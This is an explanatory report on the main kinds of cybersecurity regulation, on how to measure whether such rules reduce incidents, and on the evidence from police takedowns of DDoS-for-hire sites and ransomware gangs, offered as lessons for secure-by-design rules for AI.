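# What two decades of cybersecurity regulation show about secure-by-design rules for AI

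## Four kinds of cybersecurity rule and how they came about

Cybersecurity regulation is the law governments use to reduce attacks on computers, networks and the data they hold. Since the 1980s, legislators have written four main kinds. They have made it a crime to break into computers, required organisations to tell people when their data leaks, required organisations to manage the risks to their own systems and, most recently, required manufacturers to build products securely. Lawmakers now face much the same choice over the most capable AI models, and the record of these four kinds can inform that choice too.

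Suppose a company sells a baby monitor that streams video to a parent's phone, and a programmer's mistake lets anyone who types a certain web address watch the stream without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in a product or system that an attacker could use. The web address, or a small program that tries it on thousands of monitors, is an exploit, the means of using the flaw. If a stranger watches the stream, that is an incident, an event that harms the security of a system or its data, even if the parents never find out. The software update the company sends out to fix the mistake is a patch. A patch protects only the monitors that install it, and it can also help attackers. The Cambridge researchers Anderson and Moore noted in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that attackers often work out from a patch what the flaw was.

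Legislators also distinguish some of these ideas. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of connected products, separately defines a vulnerability, one that an adversary could use under practical conditions, and one that a malicious actor has demonstrably used. Only flaws of the last kind have led to attacks, so a rule could remove many flaws from products and still prevent few incidents.

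### Why the market undersupplies security

In 2001 Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical flaws do. Security engineers had long treated insecurity as a technical problem, to be solved with better access controls and cryptography. Systems tend to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. Anderson and Moore give the example of cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was cheating or refund the money. British banks could usually insist that their system was secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. They spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff grew careless when they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. Banks in the two countries also differ in other ways, so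 the comparison illustrates the effect of incentives but does not prove it.

The same gap exists between a product's maker and everyone else. Suppose an attacker hijacks the baby monitor, along with thousands like it, and uses them to flood a company's website with traffic. The family notices nothing and the maker loses no money, but the company does. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and Anderson and Moore compare it to air pollution. They also cite the economist Hal Varian's observation that a rational person might well spend $20 on antivirus software to save his own hard disk, but not to stop his computer from joining an attack on Microsoft. Critical infrastructure has the same problem on a larger scale. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) described how electricity companies cut costs by moving their control systems onto internet technology, although society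 would bear most of the loss from an outage.

Buyers can't punish careless software makers by shopping elsewhere, because they can't tell which products are secure. The economist George Akerlof described this problem using used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who picks at random should pay the average, $1,500. But at $1,500 nobody with a good car will sell, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Software works the same way, except that often even the seller doesn't know how secure the product is. Buyers won't pay extra for security they can't check, so makers don't invest in it.

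Speed makes this worse, because a company that hopes to dominate a market has to win over customers and outside developers early, and security work delays the launch and makes developers' lives harder. In *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that makers bore little or no liability for flaws and that almost the whole burden fell on users, the people least able to carry it. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities grew by 25,068 entries in 2022, about 69 a day, while organisations fixed on average about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

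The economic case has limits. Perfect security would not be worth having. Moore pointed out that people could end online banking fraud by giving up online banking, but they would lose more than the fraud costs them. He also noted that poor information probably leads society to spend on the wrong security measures, but doesn't show that it spends too little. Microsoft invested heavily in Windows security without any threat of liability, though by then it had already won its market. The economic case therefore justifies moving some of the cost onto whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, but it doesn't establish who that is, and each of the four kinds of rule is based on a different answer.

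### Who carries the duty, and when it bites

The legal scholar Fuster says that a key challenge of cybersecurity regulation is imposing the right obligations on the right actors. Sorting rules by who has to act, and by whether they apply before or after an incident, shows how regulators have made that choice.

Computer misuse law puts the duty on the attacker. It forbids breaking into computers, and police and prosecutors enforce it after an attack by identifying a suspect and bringing a case. The United States passed its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 and the United Kingdom its Computer Misuse Act in 1990. In 2001 the Council of Europe, a treaty organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention that commits the countries that join to outlaw the same acts and help one another investigate them.

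Breach notification law requires an organisation that held exposed data to tell the people affected, a regulator or both. California enacted the first US state law in 2002, with effect from 2003, and Alabama enacted the last in 2018, according to Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*. Legislators mainly wanted to warn people to watch for identity theft, so they defined personal information narrowly. Hawaii's definition covers a name combined with something like a Social Security number or the password to a financial account, so it would not cover stolen video from a baby monitor. Legislators also wanted to embarrass organisations into improving their security.

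State notification laws also help the US Federal Trade Commission punish companies for security failures. Since 2005 it has occasionally charged companies, including BJ's Wholesale Club and ChoicePoint, with unfair practices after large breaches, which it learned about largely through these laws. Rules that act after the event, by finding and punishing attackers or by exposing and fining the organisations they breached, form a detection-and-sanction regime.

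A risk-management duty also falls on the organisation that runs the systems, but it applies before anything has gone wrong. The organisation must assess its risks and take suitable measures, which the law largely leaves it to choose. The US Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 obliged banks to protect customer information, and regulators implemented it by requiring a written security programme and regular risk assessment without prescribing technical measures. US health rules followed in 2003. The European Union adopted its directive on network and information security (NIS) in 2016 and replaced it with the broader NIS2 in 2022. Moore saw the appeal of regulating process, since such rules depend less on fast-changing technology and are easier for inspectors to check.

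A design mandate requires manufacturers to give a product certain security properties before anyone may sell it. California's law on connected devices took effect in January 2020, and the United Kingdom's product security regime did so in April 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024. It also requires a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements.

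Risk-management duties and design mandates are the two kinds of rule that people most easily confuse, partly because a single company can be subject to both. The baby monitor's maker, if it is large enough, must protect its own offices and servers under NIS2 and must build a secure monitor under the Cyber Resilience Act. European legislators separated the two deliberately. A recital in the 2016 directive ruled out requiring companies to design a particular commercial product in a particular way, and the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on a product's remote services explicitly do not extend to the maker's network as a whole.

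Moore instead sorted the options by timing and mechanism into safety regulation before the event, liability after it, and disclosure. That scheme puts a hospital's duty to assess its risks in the same category as a software company's duty to write safer code, even though a diligent hospital cannot repair the code in equipment it has bought. His scheme also includes an option missing from the four kinds, letting victims sue software makers. Moore argued against a blanket version of this because he expected it to slow innovation and discourage volunteers who write free software, and he expected even careful companies to still ship bugs.

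Moore also doubted regulation imposed before harm occurs. Economists who modelled the choice had found that safety rules and liability work best together, but that safety rules do badly when the regulator knows little about the harm or what minimum standard to set. In 2010 Moore thought both conditions held in cybersecurity, so he turned to disclosure instead. Thirteen years later, Daniel disagreed about the standard. He wrote that experts had known since the early 2000s that a username and password alone were too weak, and that their lists of good practice had barely changed in a decade. Much of the case for design mandates depends on who is right. Daniel seems right about a short list of basics such as passwords and default settings, but knowing those basics falls far short of knowing what makes a complex product secure.

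### What "secure by design" means

Engineers developed the idea of "secure by design" long before legislators adopted the phrase. In 1970 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treated computer security as a problem of system design, and warned that software safeguards would not be enough without physical, personnel and administrative ones. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published general design principles for protecting information. Later researchers collected design patterns that would keep programmers from introducing flaws by accident. The approach of getting the architecture right instead of finding bugs one at a time came to be called "secure by design". The internet's designers, who had other priorities, kept the network simple and open and left security to the machines connected to it.

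The idea entered public policy in 1992, when guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, advised considering security while designing a system. The European Commission took up the phrase in its 2013 cybersecurity strategy. In 2018 the British government published a report titled *Secure by Design* and a voluntary code for connected consumer products, and warned that it would legislate if industry did not conform quickly. It decided to legislate in 2021. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a certification scheme. It described security by design as protecting a product from the earliest stages of development on the assumption that attacks will come, and security by default as giving the first user the most secure settings possible.

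Most later texts pair "secure by design" with "secure by default", and the two are combined here for convenience. A product is secure by design if its maker built it to resist attack without extra work by the user and switched on safe settings from the start. Default settings matter because people rarely change them. Daniel compared this to pensions, where fewer than 5% of staff opt out if their employer enrols them automatically, but only about half join if they have to enrol themselves.

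The phrase is still ambiguous in ways that matter in law. "Security" normally covers confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) and availability, and these can conflict. A monitor that shuts down whenever it detects an intruder keeps the video private but makes it unavailable to the owner. "Design" can mean a stage that ends before programming starts or a process that lasts as long as the product. On the narrow reading, a product that was sound on the day of sale satisfies the law for good, while on the broad reading the maker must also provide patches. California's statute requires reasonable security features in the device and, on its face, imposes no continuing duty, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act also covers maintenance and the handling of vulnerabilities during a support period.

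Nobody can build a product that resists every attack, so legal duties of security generally require reasonable effort rather than a particular result. A company can comply fully and still suffer an incident, or ignore the law and avoid one by luck.

Makers can also misuse the idea. In 2010 Sony cited security when it removed a feature that let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, but many owners suspected commercial motives. Printer manufacturers have given security reasons for chips that reject rivals' ink cartridges. Anderson and Moore had predicted something like this, writing that companies that neglect security while building a market add too much of it afterwards to lock their customers in.

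### Rules that fit more than one kind

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both a duty to take security measures appropriate to the risk and a duty to report breaches, so it belongs to two kinds. Alabama's 2018 notification law does too, because it also demands "reasonable security measures", as the law firm ZwillGen's *Data Security* points out. It therefore makes sense to classify each duty rather than each statute. Combining duties in one law also makes their effects harder to separate, because a fall in breaches after the GDPR could come from either duty or from the fines that enforce both.

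The GDPR also requires "data protection by design", but this is a risk-management duty rather than a design mandate, judged by who has to act. The duty falls on organisations that handle personal data, and the regulation only encourages the producers of the software they use to design for data protection.

Since 2004 the big card companies have imposed a common security standard on shops and others that handle card data. The standard closely resembles a risk-management duty, because it falls on the organisation running the systems and applies before any incident. But card companies and banks enforce it by contract, and its requirements are far more specific than those of a typical risk-management law. It is best treated as private regulation, which is useful evidence about what detailed security checklists achieve but weaker evidence about legislation.

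The hardest rule to classify is a minor one. British law requires the maker of a connected product to publish a contact to whom people can report vulnerabilities. The contact is not a property of the product, and a monitor whose maker publishes one may still have a bad password system. Article 6 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act separates the two by setting one condition for the product and another for the maker's processes, and a product may go on sale only if it meets both. It makes sense to group the British rule with the design mandates, since the maker must comply with it as a condition of sale. But evidence that makers publish contacts is weak evidence of how well their products resist attack.

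The European act also requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that this duty applies even to products sold before the main rules begin, and continues after the maker has stopped supporting them. The duty to fix vulnerabilities, by contrast, ends with the support period. The reporting rule resembles breach notification, but for product flaws instead of data leaks.

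### The order in which the rules arrived

ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, compares this history to that of the car. American states set speed limits and punished drunk drivers from the early 1900s, but Congress did not regulate the safety of the vehicles themselves until 1966. Computer regulation followed a similar path. The first design mandate in the table below took effect 34 years after the first computer misuse law, and the main duties of the most ambitious mandate do not apply until December 2027, according to the European Commission's timetable.

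| Year | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Computer misuse law |
| 1990 | UK Computer Misuse Act | Computer misuse law |
| 1999 | US Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, for banks | Risk-management duty |
| 2001 | Council of Europe convention on cybercrime | Computer misuse law |
| 2003 | California's notification law takes effect | Breach notification law |
| 2003 | US health security rule | Risk-management duty |
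| 2004 | Card industry security standard | Private standard |
| 2016 | EU NIS directive | Risk-management duty |
| 2018 | Alabama becomes the last US state with a notification law | Breach notification law |
| 2018 | GDPR starts to apply | Risk-management duty and breach notification law |
| 2020 | California's connected-device law takes effect | Design mandate |
| 2022 | EU NIS2 directive | Risk-management duty |
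| 2024 | UK product security regime takes effect | Design mandate |
| 2024 | EU Cyber Resilience Act enters into force | Design mandate |
| 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties begin (11 September) | Reporting duty on makers |
| 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act main duties begin (11 December) | Design mandate |

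## What it means to say a rule reduced incidents

A rule reduced incidents if incidents were fewer or less harmful than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual world, which lacks only the rule. Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents in the year before a law and 1,100 in the year after. The law prevented 200 incidents if there would otherwise have been 1,300, but added 50 if there would otherwise have been 1,050. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, the legal scholar Aniket Kesari noted that scholars often doubt these laws because breaches keep happening. He thought it better to ask whether people suffer less identity theft than they would have without the laws.

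The definition should include harm because a rule can help without preventing any break-ins. If a law leads companies to encrypt their customer files, thieves may steal as many files as before but be unable to read them.

### From legal duty to less harm

A rule prevents harm through a chain of steps. Suppose a law bans the sale of baby monitors that stream video without a password. The law has to get makers to comply by adding a password and signing whatever declaration it requires. Compliance has to improve practice, so that programmers really do check who is asking for the video. Better practice has to leave fewer monitors with flaws that an attacker could use, and the drop in flaws has to result in fewer strangers watching. Finally, the prevented incidents have to be ones that would have hurt somebody.

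A security rule for baby monitors can fail to reduce incidents in several ways. A maker may put a password on the monitor's main page and leave a second web address open. Families may keep their old monitors for years. Programmers may fix a flaw that no attacker would have used, and attackers who can no longer get into monitors may turn to video doorbells.

A law that most makers follow may still reduce total incidents only slightly. Suppose missing passwords cause 30% of all incidents, 80% of makers comply, and compliance fixes the problem in 70% of cases. The law then blocks 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70, or 16.8%, of incidents. If half of the blocked attackers find another way in, total incidents fall by only 8.4%, from 1,000 to 916. A survey could accurately report 80% compliance, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate the 8.4% reduction.

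Most studies measure only one link in the causal chain, often an early one, because signed declarations are easier to count than attacks. For example, breach notification laws are thought to improve security by making companies afraid of losing customers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this at the American home improvement chain Home Depot and found no drop in sales after news broke that thieves had stolen 56 million customers' card numbers. This weakens one explanation of how the laws might work, but it doesn't settle whether companies subject to them suffer fewer breaches. Kesari measured the last link, using reports of identity theft, so he could estimate a law's overall effect but not which steps produced it. Anyone who wants to copy a rule into a new field needs to know both the effect and the steps that produced it.

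### Four ways to be misled

The first problem is that rules often change how many incidents come to light. Suppose a new law both improves security and requires organisations to report incidents. If true incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 but the share reported rises from 40% to 70%, reported incidents rise from 400 to 560.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
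| Share reported | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Reported incidents | 400 | 560 | +40% |

A minister who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the law had failed. In this example, reported incidents rise whenever the reporting share exceeds 50%, because half of 800 is the original 400. Conversely, if organisations learn that a report brings a fine, they may report less, and the law will look more effective than it is. Identity theft figures have a milder form of this problem because they count complaints. Kesari considered whether notices prompt more people to complain, and judged the evidence for this weak.

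Attackers can also shift to other targets, methods or countries instead of stopping, which is called displacement. A rule can therefore cut incidents among the organisations it covers without cutting the total. Evidence of displacement requires a fall in one place and a matching rise in another. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, attackers began using flaws in web publishing tools and plug-ins at a rate of 25.8 a month in 2026, up from 6.1 in 2021. Operating systems' share of the total shrank a lot over the same period, but this is not evidence of displacement, because their monthly rate rose slightly, from 6.9 to 7.3.

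Differences in who adopts a rule, and when, can also look like effects of the rule. Companies that volunteer for a security standard were probably more careful already, so they would have suffered fewer incidents anyway. Legislators often act after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more normal one whatever they do. Residents of different American states also vary in age, internet access and credit card use, which Kesari took into account because they could affect identity theft.

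Finally, a few very large incidents dominate the totals. If a country has 1,000 breaches a year, each exposing 10,000 records, a rule that halves the number of breaches cuts the total from 10 million exposed records to 5 million. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed 147 million. If one like it happened in the rule's first year, the total would reach 152 million and the rule would seem to have made things much worse. Marriott's breach affected up to 500 million guests and Yahoo's three billion accounts. Counting breaches instead of records avoids this problem, but it gives Yahoo's breach the same weight as a clinic's lost laptop. If the largest breaches do most of the harm, a few years of data can't show whether a rule prevents them, because there may be only one, or none, in that time.

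### Estimating the counterfactual

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they look for a comparable place that didn't have it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in places that did not. Kesari illustrates it with identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a breach notification law, and New Mexico, which had not.

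| | Colorado (law) | New Mexico (no law) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 92.5 | 83.0 |
| 2007 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Change | −3.5 | +4.5 |

If Colorado had followed New Mexico, its rate would have risen by 4.5 to 97.0 reports per 100,000 people. It fell to 89.0 instead, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer reports per 100,000. Simpler comparisons give different answers. Colorado's before-and-after figures show a fall of only 3.5, and comparing the two states in 2007 alone makes Colorado, which had the law, look worse. Two states and two years illustrate the method but are far too few to establish that the law worked.

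The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two places would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the rule. They don't need to start at the same level. The assumption is more plausible if the two places moved together in earlier years, which researchers can check, but researchers can't prove that the places would have continued to do so.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that a rule in one place doesn't affect incidents in the other, which is false when attackers respond by moving. Suppose two countries have 500 incidents each, one adopts a rule, and 100 attacks move to the other. The counts become 400 and 600, so the method gives an effect of −200, although the total is still 1,000. Spillover can also hide a real benefit. A national retailer that starts encrypting all its data because of one state's law also protects customers in states without one, so the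 comparison will understate the law's effect.

When no single place makes a good comparison, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several places without the rule. They choose the weights so that the average matches the adopting place in the years before it adopted the rule. In this invented example, a state adopts a rule at the start of year 4.

| Year | Adopting state | State X | State Y | Half X, half Y |
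|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 88 | 120 | 104 |
| 3 | 108 | 96 | 120 | 108 |
| 4 | 105 | 104 | 120 | 112 |

An equal mix of X and Y matches the adopting state exactly for three years, though neither followed the same trend alone. In year 4 the mix reaches 112 and the adopting state only 105, so the estimated effect is −7. Difference-in-differences from year 3 to year 4 would have given −11 with X as the comparison and −3 with Y. The method requires data from enough earlier years and enough places without the rule. Kesari had to leave out the last states to pass notification laws because by then no states without one remained for comparison.

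This is a serious obstacle for European rules, many of which apply across the whole Union on one date. The British government also concluded that it could not build a counterfactual for its own rules on organisations' cyber risk. Sometimes a researcher can find a comparison inside the affected group. Hydari and colleagues couldn't compare Home Depot's sales before and after the breach, because they vary with the seasons, or compare Home Depot with its rival Lowe's, which might have gained the customers it lost. So they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, on the theory that customers can leave a store only if there is another one nearby. The design is clever, but it would miss any loss of customers that was equal in both groups of stores.

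### What 100,000 recorded flaws can tell

Some of these problems show up in a well-known cybersecurity number, the count of publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations give each recorded flaw an identification number, called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another tally was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

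This does not show that products became half as safe or that recent design mandates failed, because researchers can find more flaws each year even as fewer remain. Suppose a baby monitor ships with 50 flaws. Researchers find 5 in the first year and 20 in the second, when they have better tools, and the maker fixes all 25. The yearly count has quadrupled, but the monitor has half as many flaws as when it shipped.

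More searching seems to explain much of the surge in reported vulnerabilities. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching code with AI. Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), and its software can't have become fourteen times worse in between. Record-keeping also affects the count. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, cites the clearing of backlogs as well as the growth of software itself. The team that maintains the core of the Linux operating system assigns vulnerability numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the grounds that any bug could be one, according to *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026). A dip in the count can also mislead, because it often means staff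 were on holiday, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

The number of flaws that attackers used is more informative. VulnCheck counted 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, up by more than half from the 884 for 2025 in its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The 2026 count was about 1.4% of the flaws recorded, a share that had held steady since the first half of the year and was down from about 1.8% in 2025. The number still rose because the total recorded had doubled.

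Garrity (2026) calculated the 1.4% figure in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by dividing the number of flaws first seen in attacks during the half-year by the number published in that period. The result is not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw, because some of the exploited flaws were older and many of the new ones had not been public long enough to attract attackers. Zero Day Clock shows the two counts side by side but does not divide them, because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones.

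Counts of the flaws attackers used also vary by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gave 239 and put the US government's list at 82. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers found 141 in the first eight months, up from 127 in all of 2025. Since VulnCheck's and Google's counts both rose, the increase is more trustworthy than any single count. But part of it could come from closer monitoring. Garrity noted that a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 coincided with specialist companies starting to assign identification numbers on a large scale to flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, a popular website program.

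None of these figures measures the number of victims. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand, so 1,363 exploited flaws could mean almost any number of incidents. Europe's new requirement that makers report actively exploited flaws took effect 15 months ahead of the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements. If those reports feed into public lists, any comparison of 2025 with 2028 will mix the effect of better reporting with the effect of better design.

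### Ranking the evidence

From strongest to weakest, evidence that a rule reduced incidents comes in five types:

1. Comparisons over time between those who got the rule and similar ones who did not, using a measure of incidents or harm that the rule itself doesn't distort. A randomised trial would be better still, but governments rarely hand out laws by lot.
2. The same kind of comparison for a middle link, such as the number of insecure devices connected to the internet. It can show that a rule changed products, though attackers may have found other ways in.
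3. Comparisons at a single moment between those who comply and those who don't. Careful organisations are more likely to comply, so the care may explain the difference.
4. Counts before and after the rule with nothing to compare them to, including counts of recorded vulnerabilities.
5. Compliance rates, and managers' own accounts of what they changed. These are weak evidence that a rule worked but can be good evidence that it didn't, since a rule that almost everyone ignores is unlikely to have prevented much.

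## Punishing attackers: computer misuse law and police takedowns

Computer misuse law, the oldest of the four kinds of rule, does not fix the flaws in products. Legislators hoped it would make exploiting them not worth the risk. Suppose a criminal expects to earn $10,000 from an attack and would count a conviction as a loss of $1 million. If courts convict one attacker in 1,000, the expected cost is $1,000 and the attack is profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of conviction passes one in 100. In this example, making the sentence ten times as harsh would have the same effect as making conviction ten times as likely. But *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a long history of criminological research suggesting that harsh sentences do little to deter crime. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on catching more attackers and catching them sooner.

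Police can also reduce attacks without deterring anyone, by detaining attackers or by taking down servers that a gang then has to rebuild. According to The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware*, police who disrupt a criminal group generally don't expect to arrest anyone. Britain's National Crime Agency counts an operation as a disruption if it leaves the group unable to work at its usual level, even if the attacks continue.

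Borders make attackers harder to punish. Suppose a man in one country rents a server in a second country and uses it to attack a hospital in a third. The hospital's local police need the server's records before someone deletes them, and then they need the man's government to arrest him or hand him over. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues list the obstacles police face. Attackers often live in countries that are unlikely to prosecute them, victims don't always share what they know, and investigators struggle to tie an attack to a person. Police forces are also short of staff and technical resources, while gangs can easily scale up their attacks.

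### Does international cooperation deter attacks?

The Council of Europe's 2001 convention was the main attempt to fix this. Countries joined it at different times and on different terms, so researchers can compare them. A country can join but opt out of particular duties, such as preserving stored data for another country's police, by making what is called a reservation.

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but countries that had made reservations about international cooperation saw no similar fall. A summary by HKUST, Hui's university, adds that 23 of the countries had signed the convention, 12 of them with reservations, and that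 attacks fell by as much as 68.7% where countries enforced all of it. The reservation about preserving stored data was associated with more attacks.

The contrast between full and partial members is the best part of the evidence. If the countries that joined just had better defences, those with reservations should have benefited too. The pattern fits the idea that attackers care whether police can get the records. Hacker forum posts, which Hui and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, show that at least some attackers thought about the law. In 2008, one user advised others never to hack without knowing the law, since it could sometimes work in their favour.

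*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier paper by two of the three researchers, used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention cut attacks originating from a country by about 16% to 25%.

Neither figure measures the change in attacks worldwide. Hui and colleagues found that attacks rose in countries that did not enforce the convention, because some attackers switched targets. Part of the gap between enforcing and non-enforcing countries is therefore displacement, and the researchers concluded that the overall deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement would be ambiguous at best. The business has also changed since 2008, and attackers no longer need any skill because they can buy an attack online.

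### Taking down websites that sell attacks

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young, and they use the service to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. Attacks often work by reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured machines and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machines send their much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys of these machines to count attacks without taking part in them.

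Collier and colleagues used five years of this data, along with the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. Because they had no unaffected group to compare with, they predicted each week's attacks from the trend and the time of year, then measured how far the real count fell below the prediction. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, their model gave a coefficient of −0.393, meaning that attacks ran at about two thirds of the expected level (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675). They found five significant drops between June 2016 and April 2019.

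| Event | Date | Attacks compared with prediction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
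| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them, and there were so many arrests and court cases that some matches could be coincidence. Two of the five drops followed sentencings, but other sentencings had no visible effect, including a two-year sentence for the teenage operator of a booter that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. The researchers concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, and that closing many sites or shopfronts at once worked better than closing one.

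Differences between countries make it more believable that the Webstresser arrests affected the number of attacks. After the arrests, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not fall significantly in Russia, which is less likely to extradite suspects. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge.

The cheapest intervention may have been the most successful. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that these attacks were illegal. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8, a difference-in-differences of −4.8. British attacks stayed flat until August. Unlike the takedown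 estimates, this comparison has a control country, though attacks were already growing at different speeds in the two countries. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

Collier and colleagues don't think fear of prison explains this. Booter users commonly told one another that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts seem to have put off newcomers by contradicting these claims.

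### The 2022 and 2023 seizures

Police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands then tried a much larger operation. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four separate sets of attack data and the traffic to the seized websites. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, so they had reason to hope that it had worked.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under nearly the same name. The other 23 never returned, and one operator wrote that this source of income had become too risky. Visits to the sites that returned stayed 80–90% below their old level. Worldwide, attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks.

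In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. All 11 returned, within a median of 42 hours, and attack volumes showed no significant change. Operators had learned to prepare, and the median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours after the first wave to two after the second. They had also begun to put their domains out of police reach by using registrars outside the United States. American companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave but only 69% in the second.

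Even the first wave of takedowns may have reduced attacks by less than the headline estimate suggests, because attacks often dip around Christmas. In one of the four datasets, the coefficients imply that attacks fell by about 37% at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and by about 39% a year later, when there was one. Two of the other datasets showed a significant drop only in 2022, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

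Traffic to the seized booters and their replacements stayed low while attacks recovered, which suggests that customers found new booters or other ways to attack. Two large booters, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. The demand for attacks and the badly configured machines also remained.

### Ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them on a "leak page" that names victims who have not paid. Ransomware gangs are fewer and bigger than booter operators, so police might do more damage by disrupting one. Police operations against these gangs are highly publicised, and Smeets, MacColl and colleagues warn officials in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* not to mistake publicity for impact.

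Meurs and colleagues compiled data on 12,250 victims that 134 gangs had named on their leak pages up to March 2024, and on 29 interventions against the gangs, including arrests, sanctions and server seizures. Twelve of the interventions came after the gang had already stopped or changed its name. Of the 17 gangs that were still active, eight carried on, seven stopped and two rebranded. Those that carried on typically listed fewer victims than before.

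Seven out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds. The study cites an estimate that the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days, so some of the gangs would soon have stopped anyway. Members of a gang that closes can also join another, which a count of leak pages would not show.

LockBit, for a time the most active gang, is an example. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, checked its leak site every six hours for 532 days. Police took the site down on 19 February 2024 and listings dropped sharply, but the gang was back five days later. In May it posted a surge of victims, some of them relisted. After police arrested four of the gang's associates that October, new listings fell sharply again and kept falling. Until the takedown, many victims disappeared from the site more than ten days before their deadline, which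 the researchers take as a sign of payment. Afterwards, nearly all such removals came in the last five days, as if victims had become less sure that the gang would carry out its threats.

The takedown also hurt a few people it was meant to help. The gang had listed the stolen data of 83 victims for a price. After the takedown it did not list 77 of them again, but it relisted the other six without a price and probably gave their data away.

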